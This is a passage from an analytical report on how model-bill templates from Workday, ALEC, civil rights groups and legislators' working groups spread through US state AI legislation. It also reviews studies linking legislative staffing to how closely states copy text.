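*Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) says that the template explicitly served as the foundation for the bill. For the 11 other bills that share substantial text with the template, the paper reports only the overlap.

### Who copied whom

Overlapping text does not show who copied whom, and dates don't always settle it. The Lawyers' Committee released its model bill in December 2023, yet four bills introduced in 2023 resemble it. Three bills from 2023 resemble Workday's text, which became public only in March 2024. Pham and colleagues say they cannot explain those three. Legislators may have seen the template privately, or its writers may have drawn on the bills. Amendments may also have added the similar text later, since the study used only the latest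 version of each bill.

Similarly, the two 2024 bills that resemble ALEC's template may not have copied it. ALEC finalized its text in August 2024, when most legislatures had finished for the year, so either bill could have come first.

A shared template can also make two states look connected. Bills in both Illinois and New York resemble Workday's text, so comparing them would probably turn up shared passages even if their sponsors had no contact. Those two states, along with Washington, also had bills that resemble the Lawyers' Committee's template, so it makes more sense to trace each bill's source than to ask which template a state follows.

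Laws that share identical text can still have different effects. The same duty can apply to different companies if the bills define "developer" differently, or have different consequences if only one state has a regulator with the money to enforce it. Linder and colleagues similarly argue that agencies and courts will probably apply the same statutory language differently in different states.

### Repetition within states

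In the dissertation on AI bills, Kim also compared the bills' wording and found that sponsors reintroduced bills in later sessions of the same legislature and that near-duplicates appeared within a single session. Bills in different states used similar language about AI but reused little text from other states' earlier sessions. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference paper from April 2026 on more than 600 bills from 2017 to 2025, describes copying between states as rare and mostly limited to definitions.

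Much of the text repeated within a state comes from ordinary procedure, such as introducing twin bills in the two chambers. Counting similar bills without excluding these cases will overestimate how much states borrow from each other. Linder and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding pairs of bills from the same state.

Kim describes the reintroductions as strategic and the duplicates within a session as symbolic, but similar wording can't establish intent. A legislator might introduce a duplicate to get credit with voters, to give the bill a second route through the legislature, or to help a colleague who asked. A researcher would need interviews, correspondence or at least the bill's later history to tell these motives apart.

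Copying can be rare among introduced bills even if some of the few that become law are near-copies of each other. For example, 600 bills make 179,700 pairs. If three of those bills became nearly identical frontier AI laws in different states, they would account for only three pairs, about one in 60,000, and would barely affect the average similarity. Those three laws could still set the rules for the largest AI developers.

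Kim completed the dissertation in August 2025, before New York replaced its frontier law with text closer to California's and before Illinois passed its own frontier law. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the bills that followed. Massachusetts' S. 2630 reproduces the text that California had adopted and New York was about to adopt. Most frontier bills in other states add provisions of their own. Two Illinois bills, for example, include exemptions from the state's Freedom of Information Act.

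GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes Illinois's law as the third part of what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set. Coordination would produce shared text, but so would Illinois legislators copying a law they liked on their own. Evidence of coordination therefore has to come from what the people involved said and did.

Copied definitions may matter even when the laws impose different duties. If two states define "frontier developer" the same way, a company can work out once whether both laws apply to it. But a shared definition is poor evidence that a safety requirement has spread, because legislators can copy the definition and leave out the requirement.

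### Reading the provisions by hand

Someone has to read a requirement to learn whether it survived. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Watermarking* for 43 bills and laws on labeling or tracking AI-generated content. Thirty-two came from 18 states, ten from Congress and one from the European Union. They searched for documents from January 2022 to early January 2025. Only seven of the 43 became law.

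Two researchers read a sample of the documents in six rounds, settling on categories as they went. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.86 out of 1. One category is whether a document makes a suggestion, a strong suggestion or a legal mandate. A similarity score misses this distinction when "shall" becomes "may".

They then broke each document down into six parts: the content it covers, the uses it applies to, who must do what, which labeling methods are acceptable, what technical standards those methods must meet, and the penalties. Three kinds of requirement kept recurring:

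- In 26 documents, people who use AI to make certain content, such as political advertisements, must say so.
- In 14, the companies that provide AI models must mark the content their models produce.
- In 10, government agencies must develop standards.

California's SB 942 and Ohio's SB 217 are in the same group because both regulate model providers, regardless of how much wording they share. But California's law also requires providers to offer a public detection tool and sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation, while 22 of the 43 documents mention no penalty. A requirement to label content may therefore spread without the means to enforce it.

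Fábrega and colleagues also found that some terms were used more consistently than others. The documents used "content provenance" in much the same way, to mean information about where content came from and how it has changed. "Watermarking" sometimes meant a hidden pattern in an image and sometimes any method of tracking AI content. Two bills that both require a "watermark" could get a high similarity score even if companies had to do different things to comply with each.

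Hand coding is slow, and categories broad enough to compare 43 documents leave out details that may matter to a court. It also can't establish copying, since two legislatures can arrive at the same kind of requirement independently. The automated labels that Langehennig and Roney used cover far more bills, but a single label for a whole bill can't show whether one provision survived. Tracing a provision takes both a comparison of wording, to suggest where it came from, and a close reading, to see what it still requires.

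### Copied guidance for schools

Copying is easier to see outside legislation. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the advice on AI that education departments in 35 states and Puerto Rico issued to schools. Wyoming used a template from TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative, word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it.

The study found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases across the documents. This number overstates the amount of copying because the phrases overlap, so a single copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them. A stricter measure, which uses a language model to compare whole sentences, found 88 that were nearly identical.

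Guidance doesn't have to go through committee amendments or face a governor's veto, which may be why it keeps more of the template's wording than bills do, although no study has compared the two directly. A department may also see little reason to rewrite advice that schools are free to ignore.

Unlike most bills, the guidance often names its sources. Of the 36 documents, 28 cite TeachAI and 21 cite at least one other state. Memon and colleagues counted 61 citations from one state to another, with Oregon, North Carolina and Washington, which published early, among the most cited. (Memon helped write Washington's guidance.) Only eight of the 61 acknowledge taking something specific, as when Wisconsin presents material as "borrowed from" Washington. The other 53 only refer readers to another state's work. Publishing early wasn't enough to attract many citations. California published its guidance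 a month after Oregon, and only four states cite it.

States in the same region were no more likely to cite the same sources than states in different regions. Their shared material came mostly from federal law and a few national nonprofits. Without the citations, some of it could look as if states had copied it from their neighbors.

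## Evidence on who supplies the templates

Reporters and political scientists traced model bills long before anyone wrote one about AI. Most of them studied the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that brings state legislators together with companies, so their findings may not apply to templates from unions or civil rights groups.

### Groups as a source of text

Garrett and Jansa (2015), in *Interest Group Influence in Policy Diffusion Networks*, tested whether states take their wording from each other or from interest groups. They collected state laws limiting insurance coverage for abortion and state laws on the use of force in self-defense. Americans United for Life had promoted a template on abortion coverage, and ALEC had promoted one on self-defense. Garrett and Jansa calculated the cosine similarity between the texts on each subject and linked every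 law to the text it most resembled. In both resulting networks, the template was the most central text, ahead of the laws of early-adopting states.

Some of the copying was nearly complete. *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* (Jansa and Garrett, 2015), a summary for general readers, reports a similarity score of 0.948 between Oklahoma's 2011 self-defense law and ALEC's template. Oklahoma copied whole passages word for word, though it also extended the protection to business owners.

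A national group had campaigned with a template on both subjects, so the study can't show how often states rely on groups in general. A follow-up by Jansa, Hansen and Gray covered 12 issues and found that state laws resemble each other more when a model bill exists.

ALEC based its self-defense template on a law that Florida passed early in 2005, and adopted the template the same year. Oklahoma was therefore copying Florida's policy by way of ALEC. According to Brookings, ALEC also turned a Texas law on disclosing fracking chemicals and an Arizona law against "sanctuary cities" into models. A network with ALEC at its center doesn't show whether ALEC invented a policy or passed it along.

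### Which legislators use ALEC's bills

*Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) gives the most detailed account of ALEC's methods. Legislators paid ALEC $50 a year and companies paid between $7,000 and $25,000. Both groups sat on task forces that drafted model bills, which then needed the board's approval. The New York Times found minutes of meetings at which corporate members had blocked drafts that most of the legislators wanted, although ALEC says legislators have the final say. Members also got research help, expert witnesses and conferences. In the early 1990s ALEC boasted of answering 100 to 200 research requests a month from legislators.

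Hertel-Fernandez obtained an internal ALEC scorecard for 1995 that listed 231 laws based on the group's model bills. The median state passed three. Using a survey of legislators from the same year, he found that states passed more ALEC bills where legislators were more conservative and where they spent less of their time on policy, as opposed to campaigning and helping constituents. His statistical model predicts 14 ALEC laws for the state whose legislators spent the smallest share of their time on policy, and about two for the state where they spent the largest.

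Hertel-Fernandez then looked at 1,236 legislators in ten states. Those with no committee leadership post were predicted to rely on ALEC models for 17 percent of the bills they sponsored, compared with 7 percent for those with three or more posts. Committee leaders usually have more staff and know their subject better, so he reads this as a sign that legislators turn to ALEC for help they can't get elsewhere. About 36 percent of the legislators who were not Republicans had sponsored at least one ALEC bill.

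Hertel-Fernandez also argues that a lack of resources and conservative views reinforce each other, but his evidence for this is weak. The coefficient for the combination is 0.008 with a standard error of 0.049 in the comparison of states, and −0.092 with a standard error of 0.087 in the comparison of legislators, so neither is distinguishable from zero. His predictions show a bigger effect of resources among conservatives, but this would appear even without reinforcement, because in models of this kind the same proportional effect adds more bills where the starting number is higher, and conservatives start with a higher number.

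The main results are also only correlations from a single year. The scorecard is ALEC's own count, although Hertel-Fernandez found nearly all of the listed laws when he checked ten states. Legislators' statements support his explanation. Gene Whisnant, an Oregon representative, called ALEC a great resource for a part-time legislator whose staff was his wife, working half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week outside the session.

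Mary Kroeger used a different method to detect copied text. According to Jansa and Garrett's summary, she apparently found that legislators with more experience, more resources and more conservative views were more likely to introduce ALEC bills. Both researchers agree about ideology, but their findings on experience and resources are opposite. The researchers may be measuring different things, since a legislator can serve for many years without leading a committee. An experienced legislator may also introduce more bills of every kind, including more of ALEC's, while relying on ALEC for a smaller share of them. The claim that novices are the main users of templates is therefore plausible but unproven.

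### The 2019 count of copied bills

USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published the best-known count of copied bills in 2019. The two newspapers compared nearly a million bills from all 50 states and Congress with known model legislation. They found that legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation over eight years, and that more than 2,100 of them became law.

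Copied bills were about 1 percent of the total, and roughly 21 percent of them passed, a higher rate than usual for state bills. The templates may have helped, but groups also choose their causes and states, and have good reason to concentrate where they expect to win.

The count understates special interests' influence in some ways and overstates it in others. It misses bills that reword a template's idea and bills copied from templates the reporters didn't know about. But a copied bill isn't necessarily a win for a special interest, since some templates required sex offenders to register or made it easier for members of the military to vote.

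Reporters also interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills, and half said they knew the text came from a template. Another 20 said they didn't know the source or claimed to have written at least part of the bill. Five insisted that the work was their own, even though several passages matched a template nearly word for word.

A legislator's name on a bill is poor evidence that the legislator knows where it came from. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania Republican, put his name to 72 copied bills, more than any other state legislator, and said he was stunned to learn this. He was the main sponsor of only one, a workplace smoking ban from a liberal group. He signed on to the others after reading short memos from colleagues, which summarize a bill without including its text or naming its author.

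The reporters also found that in 2017 the office of Wisconsin's Assembly speaker sent the legislature's lawyers a model bill on campus speech by the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank in Arizona, and asked them to have it "drafted as stated". The bill failed in Wisconsin, but legislators in 13 states introduced the same model.

### Workday's bill on automated decisions

By 2024 rules for AI in consequential decisions, such as hiring and lending, were the most common approach to regulating AI in state legislatures, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The best-documented AI template belongs to this group. It came from Workday, whose software helps employers manage staff and screen job applicants, and which would have to comply with such laws itself. In March 2024 reporters revealed a draft of Workday's model bill, marked confidential, in The Record's *How software giant Workday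 is driving state legislation to regulate AI*. They found language closely resembling its central parts in six states' bills. But the evidence of Workday's involvement varies a lot by state:

| State | Introduced in 2024 | Evidence besides the shared text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington | 8 January | The sponsor, Clyde Shavers, said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies |
| New York | 8 January | None reported |
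| Connecticut | 7 February | The sponsor, James Maroney, said Workday had sent him its model and he had considered its ideas |
| Rhode Island | 7 February | None reported; Workday said it had not lobbied on AI there |
| Illinois | 8 February | None reported; Workday said it had not lobbied on AI there |
| California | 15 February | Workday said in the sponsor's press release that it had contributed to the bill |

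Workday's denial about the Illinois and Rhode Island bills could be true even if both contain its text. A sponsor in either state could have copied another state's bill or received the template from a colleague. Shavers, for example, said he had talked to the California legislator whose bill Workday supported.

Drafting, lobbying and endorsement are also easy to confuse. A company that supplies wording has helped draft a bill, whether or not it then lobbies for it. Microsoft endorsed the California bill in the same press release as Workday, but that doesn't show that Microsoft wrote any of it. Lobbying without drafting is also common. Chandler Morse, a Workday lobbyist, urged Maryland legislators in October 2023 to settle on a common model with other states, and five months later nobody there had introduced a bill.

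Even in California, it is unclear who borrowed from whom. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2930 in February 2024, after a first attempt, AB 331, in January 2023 (Fletcher, 2025, *CA Legislator to Revive AI Anti Discrimination Bill in 2025*). Morse was urging other legislators to follow Bauer-Kahan's lead. Workday may have supplied wording for her first bill, or it may have based its template partly on her text, much as ALEC based a template on Florida's law. Either might explain some of the early matches that Pham and colleagues could not account for.

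The template's most disputed clause defines which software is covered. A system is covered only if its maker "specifically developed and marketed" it, or somebody "specifically modified" it, to be the "controlling factor" in a consequential decision. Very similar wording appeared in all six states' bills.

Suppose an employer uses software to rank 500 applications, and a recruiter reads the top 20 and interviews five people. The software has in practice rejected 480 applicants, but its maker sells it as a tool to assist recruiters, and the recruiter chose the five. The employer can therefore say that a human controlled the decision. The clause would then exempt the employer from the law's duties for this software, however much the ranking mattered.

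Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights advocacy group, said the clause creates "a loophole that swallows the entire law". Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, pointed out that an employer claiming the exemption wouldn't have to tell workers that it used AI, which would make the claim hard to challenge. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that the template gives workers no right to sue.

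Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those in which an informed person uses AI's suggestions and remains accountable. This is reasonable, because a recruiter who reads every application and glances at a score is doing something quite different from one who never sees 480 of them. But the clause doesn't distinguish between them, because it depends mainly on how the maker designed and marketed the software rather than on how the employer uses it.

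Critics also wanted independent audits. Under Workday's template, companies carry out impact assessments on their own systems. Workday defended these assessments as a "tried and tested tool" and noted that California's attorney general and Civil Rights Department would oversee compliance with the bill there. Scherer replied that a company assessing itself has a conflict of interest. Workday's defense also doesn't address the "controlling factor" clause, since a company that considers its software exempt under that clause has no assessment to carry out.

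None of the six bills became law. California's AB 2930 failed in 2024, and Bauer-Kahan planned a third version for 2025. Connecticut's SB 2 passed the state senate in 2024 but not the house, and Maroney's 2025 version failed as well. In a *Q&A* with Pluribus News, a news service on state policy, he said he would try again.

The template spread widely among introduced bills but produced no statute in these six states. Its influence on bills elsewhere depends on what counts as a match. *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace*, a guide from the Communications Workers of America, a union, lists "Workday bills" in at least 11 states, including Colorado, citing a presentation by the Center for Democracy and Technology. Yet the guide also recommends Colorado's 2024 law as an example of pro-worker legislation. The list doesn't give bill numbers, so it may refer to another Colorado bill. If it refers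 to the 2024 law, the union is both praising and condemning the same text, which could happen if the law borrowed the template's structure but changed the parts that critics disliked. Colorado's law covers AI that is a "substantial factor" in a decision, a broader test than "controlling".

### The lawmakers' working group

A Workday executive also presented the company's proposals on 1 March 2024 to a working group that James Maroney, the Connecticut senator, had convened so that legislators could share ideas.

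Maroney had done something similar for data privacy. The Record describes him as the lead sponsor of an industry-friendly Connecticut privacy law that many states copied, partly because he ran a multistate group that tried to harmonize their bills. It adds that Amazon had written privacy legislation that became a model in several states. Maroney hoped to repeat the method for AI before each state took a different approach.

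Maroney told reporters in May 2023 that he planned a multistate AI working group, which grew from more than 60 legislators to over 200 from at least 45 states by October 2024, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that works with companies and policymakers, ran the group. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) named the members of its bipartisan steering committee, which Maroney chaired. Some meetings were open to outside experts, and others were only for legislators and their staff.

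Maroney wrote Connecticut's SB 2 of 2024 with the group's help, according to Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024). SB 2 also contained text from Workday's template, so a single bill can draw on both lobbyists and a group of lawmakers.

NewDEAL's *State Senator James Maroney Assembles AI Regulation Consortium*, a page from a network of Democratic officials, reports a hope that more than a dozen states would pass bills following the group's guidelines. In December 2024, 62 legislators from 32 states signed an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, announcing that the group would release draft model bills by early January. But they warned that a model bill by some members would not imply endorsement by the others. The signatories included Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored Colorado's 2024 law, and Alex Bores,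 who sponsored New York's frontier law, but also Daniel Zolnikov of Montana, who soon afterwards sponsored a law to limit regulation of computing. Membership in the group is thus weak evidence of what a legislator's bill will contain.

The Future of Privacy Forum withdrew from the working group in February 2025. Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, said critics had misrepresented the group and that he did not want the dispute to damage the think tank's nonpartisan reputation. He denied that it had played any role in a Texas AI bill by Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican on the steering committee. He said Capriglione had worked on that bill with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank.

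In a letter of 7 April from the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), which he chairs, Senator Ted Cruz criticized the Future of Privacy Forum and listed the Texas, Colorado and Virginia bills as state laws "developed with FPF's assistance". He gave no evidence that the think tank had written any of their text. Only Colorado's was a law, since Virginia's governor had vetoed that state's bill two weeks earlier and the Texas bill was still pending. Cruz's stronger point was that the think tank had refused to name the working group's members beyond the steering committee. He also suggested that federal grants had paid for its work with the states. Polonetsky had already said that no grant money funded the working group and that over 90 percent of the organization's funding came from the private sector. That answers the suspicion about government money, but it would not reassure anyone worried about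 corporate influence.

It is unclear who coordinates the working group now, as the Future of Privacy Forum named no successor when it left. The closest replacement is the State AI Policy Forum, which Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy launched on 26 September 2025. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* describes it as a new group that would give legislators a fresh start, rather than as a continuation of the old one.

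Princeton's forum has a narrower purpose. Kshirsagar (2025) says in *The State AI Policy Forum* that the forum will focus on knowledge and understanding, not on outcomes or advocacy, and he mentions no plan to write model bills. A steering committee of state legislators guides the choice of topics. Sessions are by invitation, and participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it. These rules may encourage frank discussion, but they will also make ideas harder to trace from the forum into a bill.

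### What other groups' templates would do

The template from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law takes nearly the opposite position from Workday's on enforcement. The AI Civil Rights Act, the bill in Congress based on the committee's template, would require independent auditors to evaluate systems that affect important decisions and would let people who suffer discrimination sue. Workday's template has neither provision. But both templates regulate automated decisions, define developers and deployers, and call for assessments, so a tracker that sorts bills by subject would group them together.

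The Communications Workers' guide has "model legislation" in its title but contains no bill text. It lists what the union wants, including independent evaluation of AI systems for bias, human review of automated decisions on request, and a ban on using AI to identify or punish union organizers. A legislator who agreed with all of it would still need someone to write the bill, so software that compares wording would probably not detect the union's influence.

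The union also refers readers to groups that do write legislative text. A committee affiliated with the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, has assembled a menu of model provisions on workplace surveillance and automated management. The Labor Center at the University of California, Berkeley, was developing a similar menu. Legislators can easily adopt one provision from a menu and leave out the others. Consumer Reports was writing a stronger version of Colorado's law to introduce in friendly states, a case of planned reinvention by an outside group.

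ALEC's Model State Artificial Intelligence Act imposes few duties on companies. Its main provisions create a state office for AI policy and a program that lets companies test products under relaxed rules. Utah enacted a law with both features in March 2024, five months before ALEC finalized its text, so ALEC is more likely to have borrowed from Utah than Utah from ALEC.

"Right to compute" bills try to prevent regulation. Montana passed the first such law, sponsored by Zolnikov, in 2025. It lets the government restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only when the restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. ALEC later adopted a model bill on the same subject. A later legislature can still pass a frontier safety law, because a new statute can override an ordinary statute of this kind. In the meantime, the earlier statute can limit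 what state agencies and cities do, and it gives companies an argument to use in court. The Montana law also contains a safety provision, which requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls.

The groups involved in frontier and child safety bills are often easier to identify in California, where an outside organization that proposes a bill and works to pass it is called its sponsor. The sponsors of SB 1047, the frontier safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is concerned with catastrophic risk, and Encode, a youth-led advocacy group. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, sponsored AB 1064, a bill on children's use of companion chatbots that Newsom vetoed in 2025. Sponsorship is better evidence of involvement than an endorsement, but it doesn't show which sentences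 a group wrote. AI developers also publish proposals for legislators to draw on, such as Anthropic's 2025 transparency framework.

### Whether templates help or hide influence

One argument for templates is that legislators lack time. Allison Anderman of the Giffords Law Center, a gun control group, said in the 2019 investigation, "This is how all laws are written." Few legislators could write a workable definition of a frontier model unaided, and a bad definition can exempt the companies a law is meant to cover or include thousands it isn't. Common wording is also useful in itself. The National Press Foundation's *How to Report on "Copycat Legislation," from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* points out that most opioid bills use a standard definition of opioids. Shavers wanted legislators to work together on AI so that companies would not face conflicting rules.

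But when states adopt the same text, they adopt its mistakes and loopholes along with its good rules. If all six states had enacted the "controlling factor" clause, employers would have had the same obligations in each state and the same way to avoid them. The benefit of uniformity therefore depends on what the shared text requires, and the people most affected may have had no part in writing it.

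Another objection to templates is that legislators may introduce them without knowing enough about them. Patrick Hope, a Virginia Democrat, said in 2013 that even progressive colleagues introduced ALEC bills because they had heard only one side and had no staff to find out more. In Colorado, Senator Jerry Sonnenberg introduced ALEC's bill on asbestos lawsuits in 2017 and relied on an expert witness, Mark Behrens, to explain it. Sonnenberg said he hadn't known that Behrens worked for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which campaigns to limit lawsuits. Behrens was also a co-chairman of ALEC's civil justice task force and testified for the bill in at least 13 states.

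Legislators are in principle accountable to voters whatever the source of a bill, as ALEC argues, but voters can't easily judge an influence they don't know about. The Center for Public Integrity reports that a person or group can write a model bill without registering as a lobbyist or appearing in campaign finance records. Opponents of a school voucher program in Arizona want sponsors to name the source of a model bill in the bill's notes. The Center also reports that Chris Taylor, a Democratic legislator in Wisconsin, proposed that groups such as ALEC register as lobbyists.

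Requiring a bill's notes to disclose who supplied its text would help most where shared wording is the only evidence of the source, as with the New York, Illinois and Rhode Island bills that resemble Workday's. It would have added little in California, where the sponsor's press release quoted Workday's lobbyist. The rule would also need to cover amendments to capture wording that a company suggests later, in committee.

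## Whether legislatures with few staff copy more, and copy mistakes

Virginia legislator Patrick Hope thought his colleagues introduced ALEC's bills partly because they had no staff to look into them. If lack of staff is a common reason for copying, legislatures with few staff should copy more closely, and they may also miss errors in what they copy. The evidence that they copy more is fairly good, but the evidence about errors is mostly anecdotal. Almost all of this research covers older policies, such as school vouchers and bans on selling e-cigarettes to minors, so it can only suggest what to expect from AI bills.

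### The Squire index

Researchers often measure legislative professionalism with an index that the political scientist Peverill Squire developed. It compares a state legislature with Congress on members' pay, days in session and staff per member, then averages the three ratios. A legislature that matched Congress on all three would score 1. One that pays 40 percent of a congressional salary, meets on 60 percent as many days and has 20 percent as many staff per member would score 0.4.

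In Squire's figures for 2003, New Hampshire had the lowest score, 0.027, and California the highest, 0.626. Iowa's legislature is about average, and the Illinois legislature scores roughly 0.1 higher.

Two legislatures may get the same average score even if one has long sessions and few lawyers and the other has short sessions and many lawyers. That difference matters for drafting because lawyers are most likely to notice that a borrowed definition doesn't work.

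### Twelve policies and nearly 400 laws

In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018) used the index to test whether less professional legislatures copy more. They collected nearly 400 laws on 12 policies that spread among the states between 1982 and 2014. The policies included life sentences after a third felony, recycling of old electronics, and "safe haven" laws, which protect people who leave a baby with the authorities.

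The researchers chose the policies for variety. Four were conservative, four liberal and four moderate, and outside organizations had written model bills for six of them. The researchers acknowledge that the policies aren't a random sample of state laws.

They used cosine similarity to compare each law's word counts with those of every earlier state's law on the same policy, and kept the highest score on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 63. Any two laws on recycling televisions will share many words, so this doesn't mean that states copied 63 percent of their text.

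Only states that adopt a policy have a text to score, which can bias the comparison. Suppose small legislatures pass electronics recycling laws only when a member knows the subject well. The few that do would then look unusually original, and a simple comparison would understate how much small legislatures copy in general. Hansen and colleagues therefore used a Heckman selection model, which estimates adoption and copying in two stages.

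The first stage follows each state year by year until it adopts, as in event history analysis, and estimates the chance of adoption:

P(adopt) = Φ(c₀ + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + …)

The z's are facts about the state and the policy, such as the state's income and whether a bordering state already has the policy. The c's are coefficients, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The second stage covers only the states that adopted:

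similarity = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + kλ

Here the x's include professionalism, the number of years since the first state adopted the policy, and whether a model bill exists. The last term corrects for bias. λ, which is calculated from the first stage, is large when a state adopted a policy it had seemed unlikely to adopt. If k were 0, the correction would make no difference. k was −10.8, so unlikely adopters tended to copy less than the other factors would predict.

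This setup assumes that legislators first decide whether they want a policy and then settle the wording. Hansen and colleagues consider this realistic for most bills, because most legislators vote on the general idea or follow their party, and changes in wording rarely change their votes. The assumption fits New York's frontier AI law poorly, because Governor Hochul agreed to sign it only if the legislature changed the text.

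### The gap between New Hampshire and California

Each additional 0.1 on the Squire index was associated with a similarity score about 3.5 points lower. The model predicts a score 20.7 points lower for a law in California than for a comparable one in New Hampshire, a large gap given that the scores have a standard deviation of 22.

For example, Indiana's safe haven law of 2000 scored 71.2 against the Texas law of 1999, where 100 is an exact match. Indiana kept much of Texas's wording but changed the age limit for babies and added protection for the identity of the person leaving the child.

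The gap shrinks under stricter tests. A Heckman model assumes that the unexplained variation in both stages follows a normal distribution, but in these data it did not. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a robust model that doesn't need this assumption. They also ran a version that accounts for laws being more uniform on some policies than on others.

| Version of the model | Predicted gap between New Hampshire and California | Staff spending on its own | Staff spending alongside session length and pay |
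| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 20.7 points | Significant | Significant |
| Allowing for differences between policies | About 18 points | Significant | Not significant |
| Robust | About 13 points | Significant | Not significant |

(The gaps of 18 and 13 points come from multiplying each model's coefficient by the difference between the two states' index scores.)

The overall result holds in all three versions, so it is reasonable to believe that well-equipped legislatures copied less of these 12 policies. The robust figure of about 13 points is probably the safer one. Higher scores on an alternative index, which political scientists Daniel Bowen and Zachary Greene update every two years, were also associated with less copying.

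Staff spending is the most likely cause of the difference in copying. When the researchers tested the three components separately, more spending on staff, longer sessions and higher pay were each associated with less copying. When they included all three in the standard model, only staff spending remained significant. But it lost significance in the robust model too, though the estimate was still in the same direction, and Hansen and colleagues call the finding suggestive. The size of the effect is also unclear, because the dollar amounts in the manuscript's text don't match its coefficients. The study doesn't establish that hiring more staff would make a legislature's laws more original.

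Some of the apparent effect of professionalism may also come from differences between the states themselves. Well-equipped legislatures are mostly in large, rich states, which have more interest groups asking for amendments and more existing law for a new bill to fit. The copying stage of the model doesn't adjust for population or income.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap as well. The first state to adopt a policy gets a score of 0, because it had no earlier law to copy. Several of these states have well-equipped legislatures, including California on electronics recycling and Massachusetts on letting doctors apologize without admitting fault. The model's adjustments for the order and timing of adoption should remove part of this distortion, but perhaps not all.

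Changes to numbers don't affect the score at all, because the researchers deleted numbers from the texts before comparing them. A state that cut the maximum fine in a copied law from $1,000,000 to $10,000 would seem to have changed nothing. This would be a serious omission for frontier AI laws, because numerical thresholds determine which developers a law covers.

### Templates and timing

Laws on policies with a model bill scored about nine or ten points higher than laws on policies without one. This compares six policies with six others, and the two groups may differ in other ways. When the researchers allowed each policy its own average, the estimate became too imprecise to be useful.

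Hansen and colleagues split the policies into those with and without a model bill. Professional legislatures copied less in both groups, by similar amounts, so model bills don't explain why less professional legislatures copied more. A well-staffed legislature that starts from a model bill is therefore more likely to change it than one with few staff.

Later adopters also copied more than early ones. In the standard model, a state that adopted a policy tenth, eight years after the first, would score about ten points higher than a state that adopted it at the start. Hansen and colleagues think states experiment at first and then settle on common wording. But some of the increase is automatic, because a later law has more earlier laws to resemble and the researchers kept only the closest match. So a rise in similarity among AI laws over the next few years would be weak evidence that legislatures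 were becoming less careful.

### Small legislatures rewrite complex policies too

A follow-up, *Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures* (Hansen and Jansa, 2021), covered 18 policies from 1983 to 2014 and measured how complex each one was. Hansen and Jansa expected well-equipped legislatures to have their biggest advantage on complex policies, which take the most expertise to adapt.

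States rewrote complex policies more than simple ones. High-resource legislatures rewrote more than low-resource ones on average, but both rewrote complex policies at about the same rate, so the average difference must come mainly from simpler policies.

A legislature with few staff might copy a short bill closely but change a long one heavily. A ban on selling a product to children can be short, and it may need little more than new section numbers to fit another state's code. A law with reporting duties, exemptions and a role for the attorney general has to work with the state's existing agencies and courts, so even a drafting office with few lawyers must change it. A long bill also gives lobbyists more provisions to fight over. A small legislature may end up with a heavily altered bill because many people asked for changes, even though nobody studied the whole text.

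Hansen and Jansa describe low-resource legislatures as working to adapt complex policies. This is a fair reading of the result, but a legislature could also make a complex bill worse by changing it a great deal.

### Which pattern AI bills follow

Frontier safety bills and bills on automated decisions resemble the complex policies because they contain many definitions, and companies' duties depend on those definitions. A ban on sexual deepfakes or a rule that chatbots must tell users they aren't human is simpler. If AI bills follow the older pattern, small legislatures will copy simple bills more than large ones do, but will rewrite complex bills about as much as large ones do. This is only a prediction, because the older studies ended in 2014.

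Pham and colleagues' comparison of state AI bills with three model bills gives a rough indication of whether legislatures with few staff copy more. It found 20 matches among 1,564 bills. New York, Massachusetts and California, which had introduced the most AI bills, had 7 matches among 407 bills, or 1.7 percent. The remaining states and Washington, D.C., had 13 among 1,157, or 1.1 percent. Only the matches in Rhode Island and Utah came from legislatures that NCSL classes as part-time.

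There is no sign in these numbers that small legislatures relied more on the three templates, though 20 matches are too few to rule it out. The matches also involve introduced bills, whereas Hansen and colleagues studied enacted laws. A sponsor in a large legislature can introduce a template as easily as a sponsor in a small one. Staff may have most of their effect later, when a committee reviews and rewrites the bill.

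The frontier laws can't show whether legislatures with few staff copy more, or copy mistakes, because California, New York and Illinois all have well-staffed legislatures. New York's near-copy of California's text also came from the governor, so a shortage of legislative staff is a poor explanation for it.

Chatbot laws should provide a better test, because smaller legislatures have passed them too. Brennen counted 14 such laws by July 2026, which would give a very imprecise estimate on their own. Hansen and colleagues studied school vouchers, which had only 11 adopters, but they combined them with 11 other policies. A good study would also have to check the laws for errors, since copying a sound provision does no harm.

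### Copying what works

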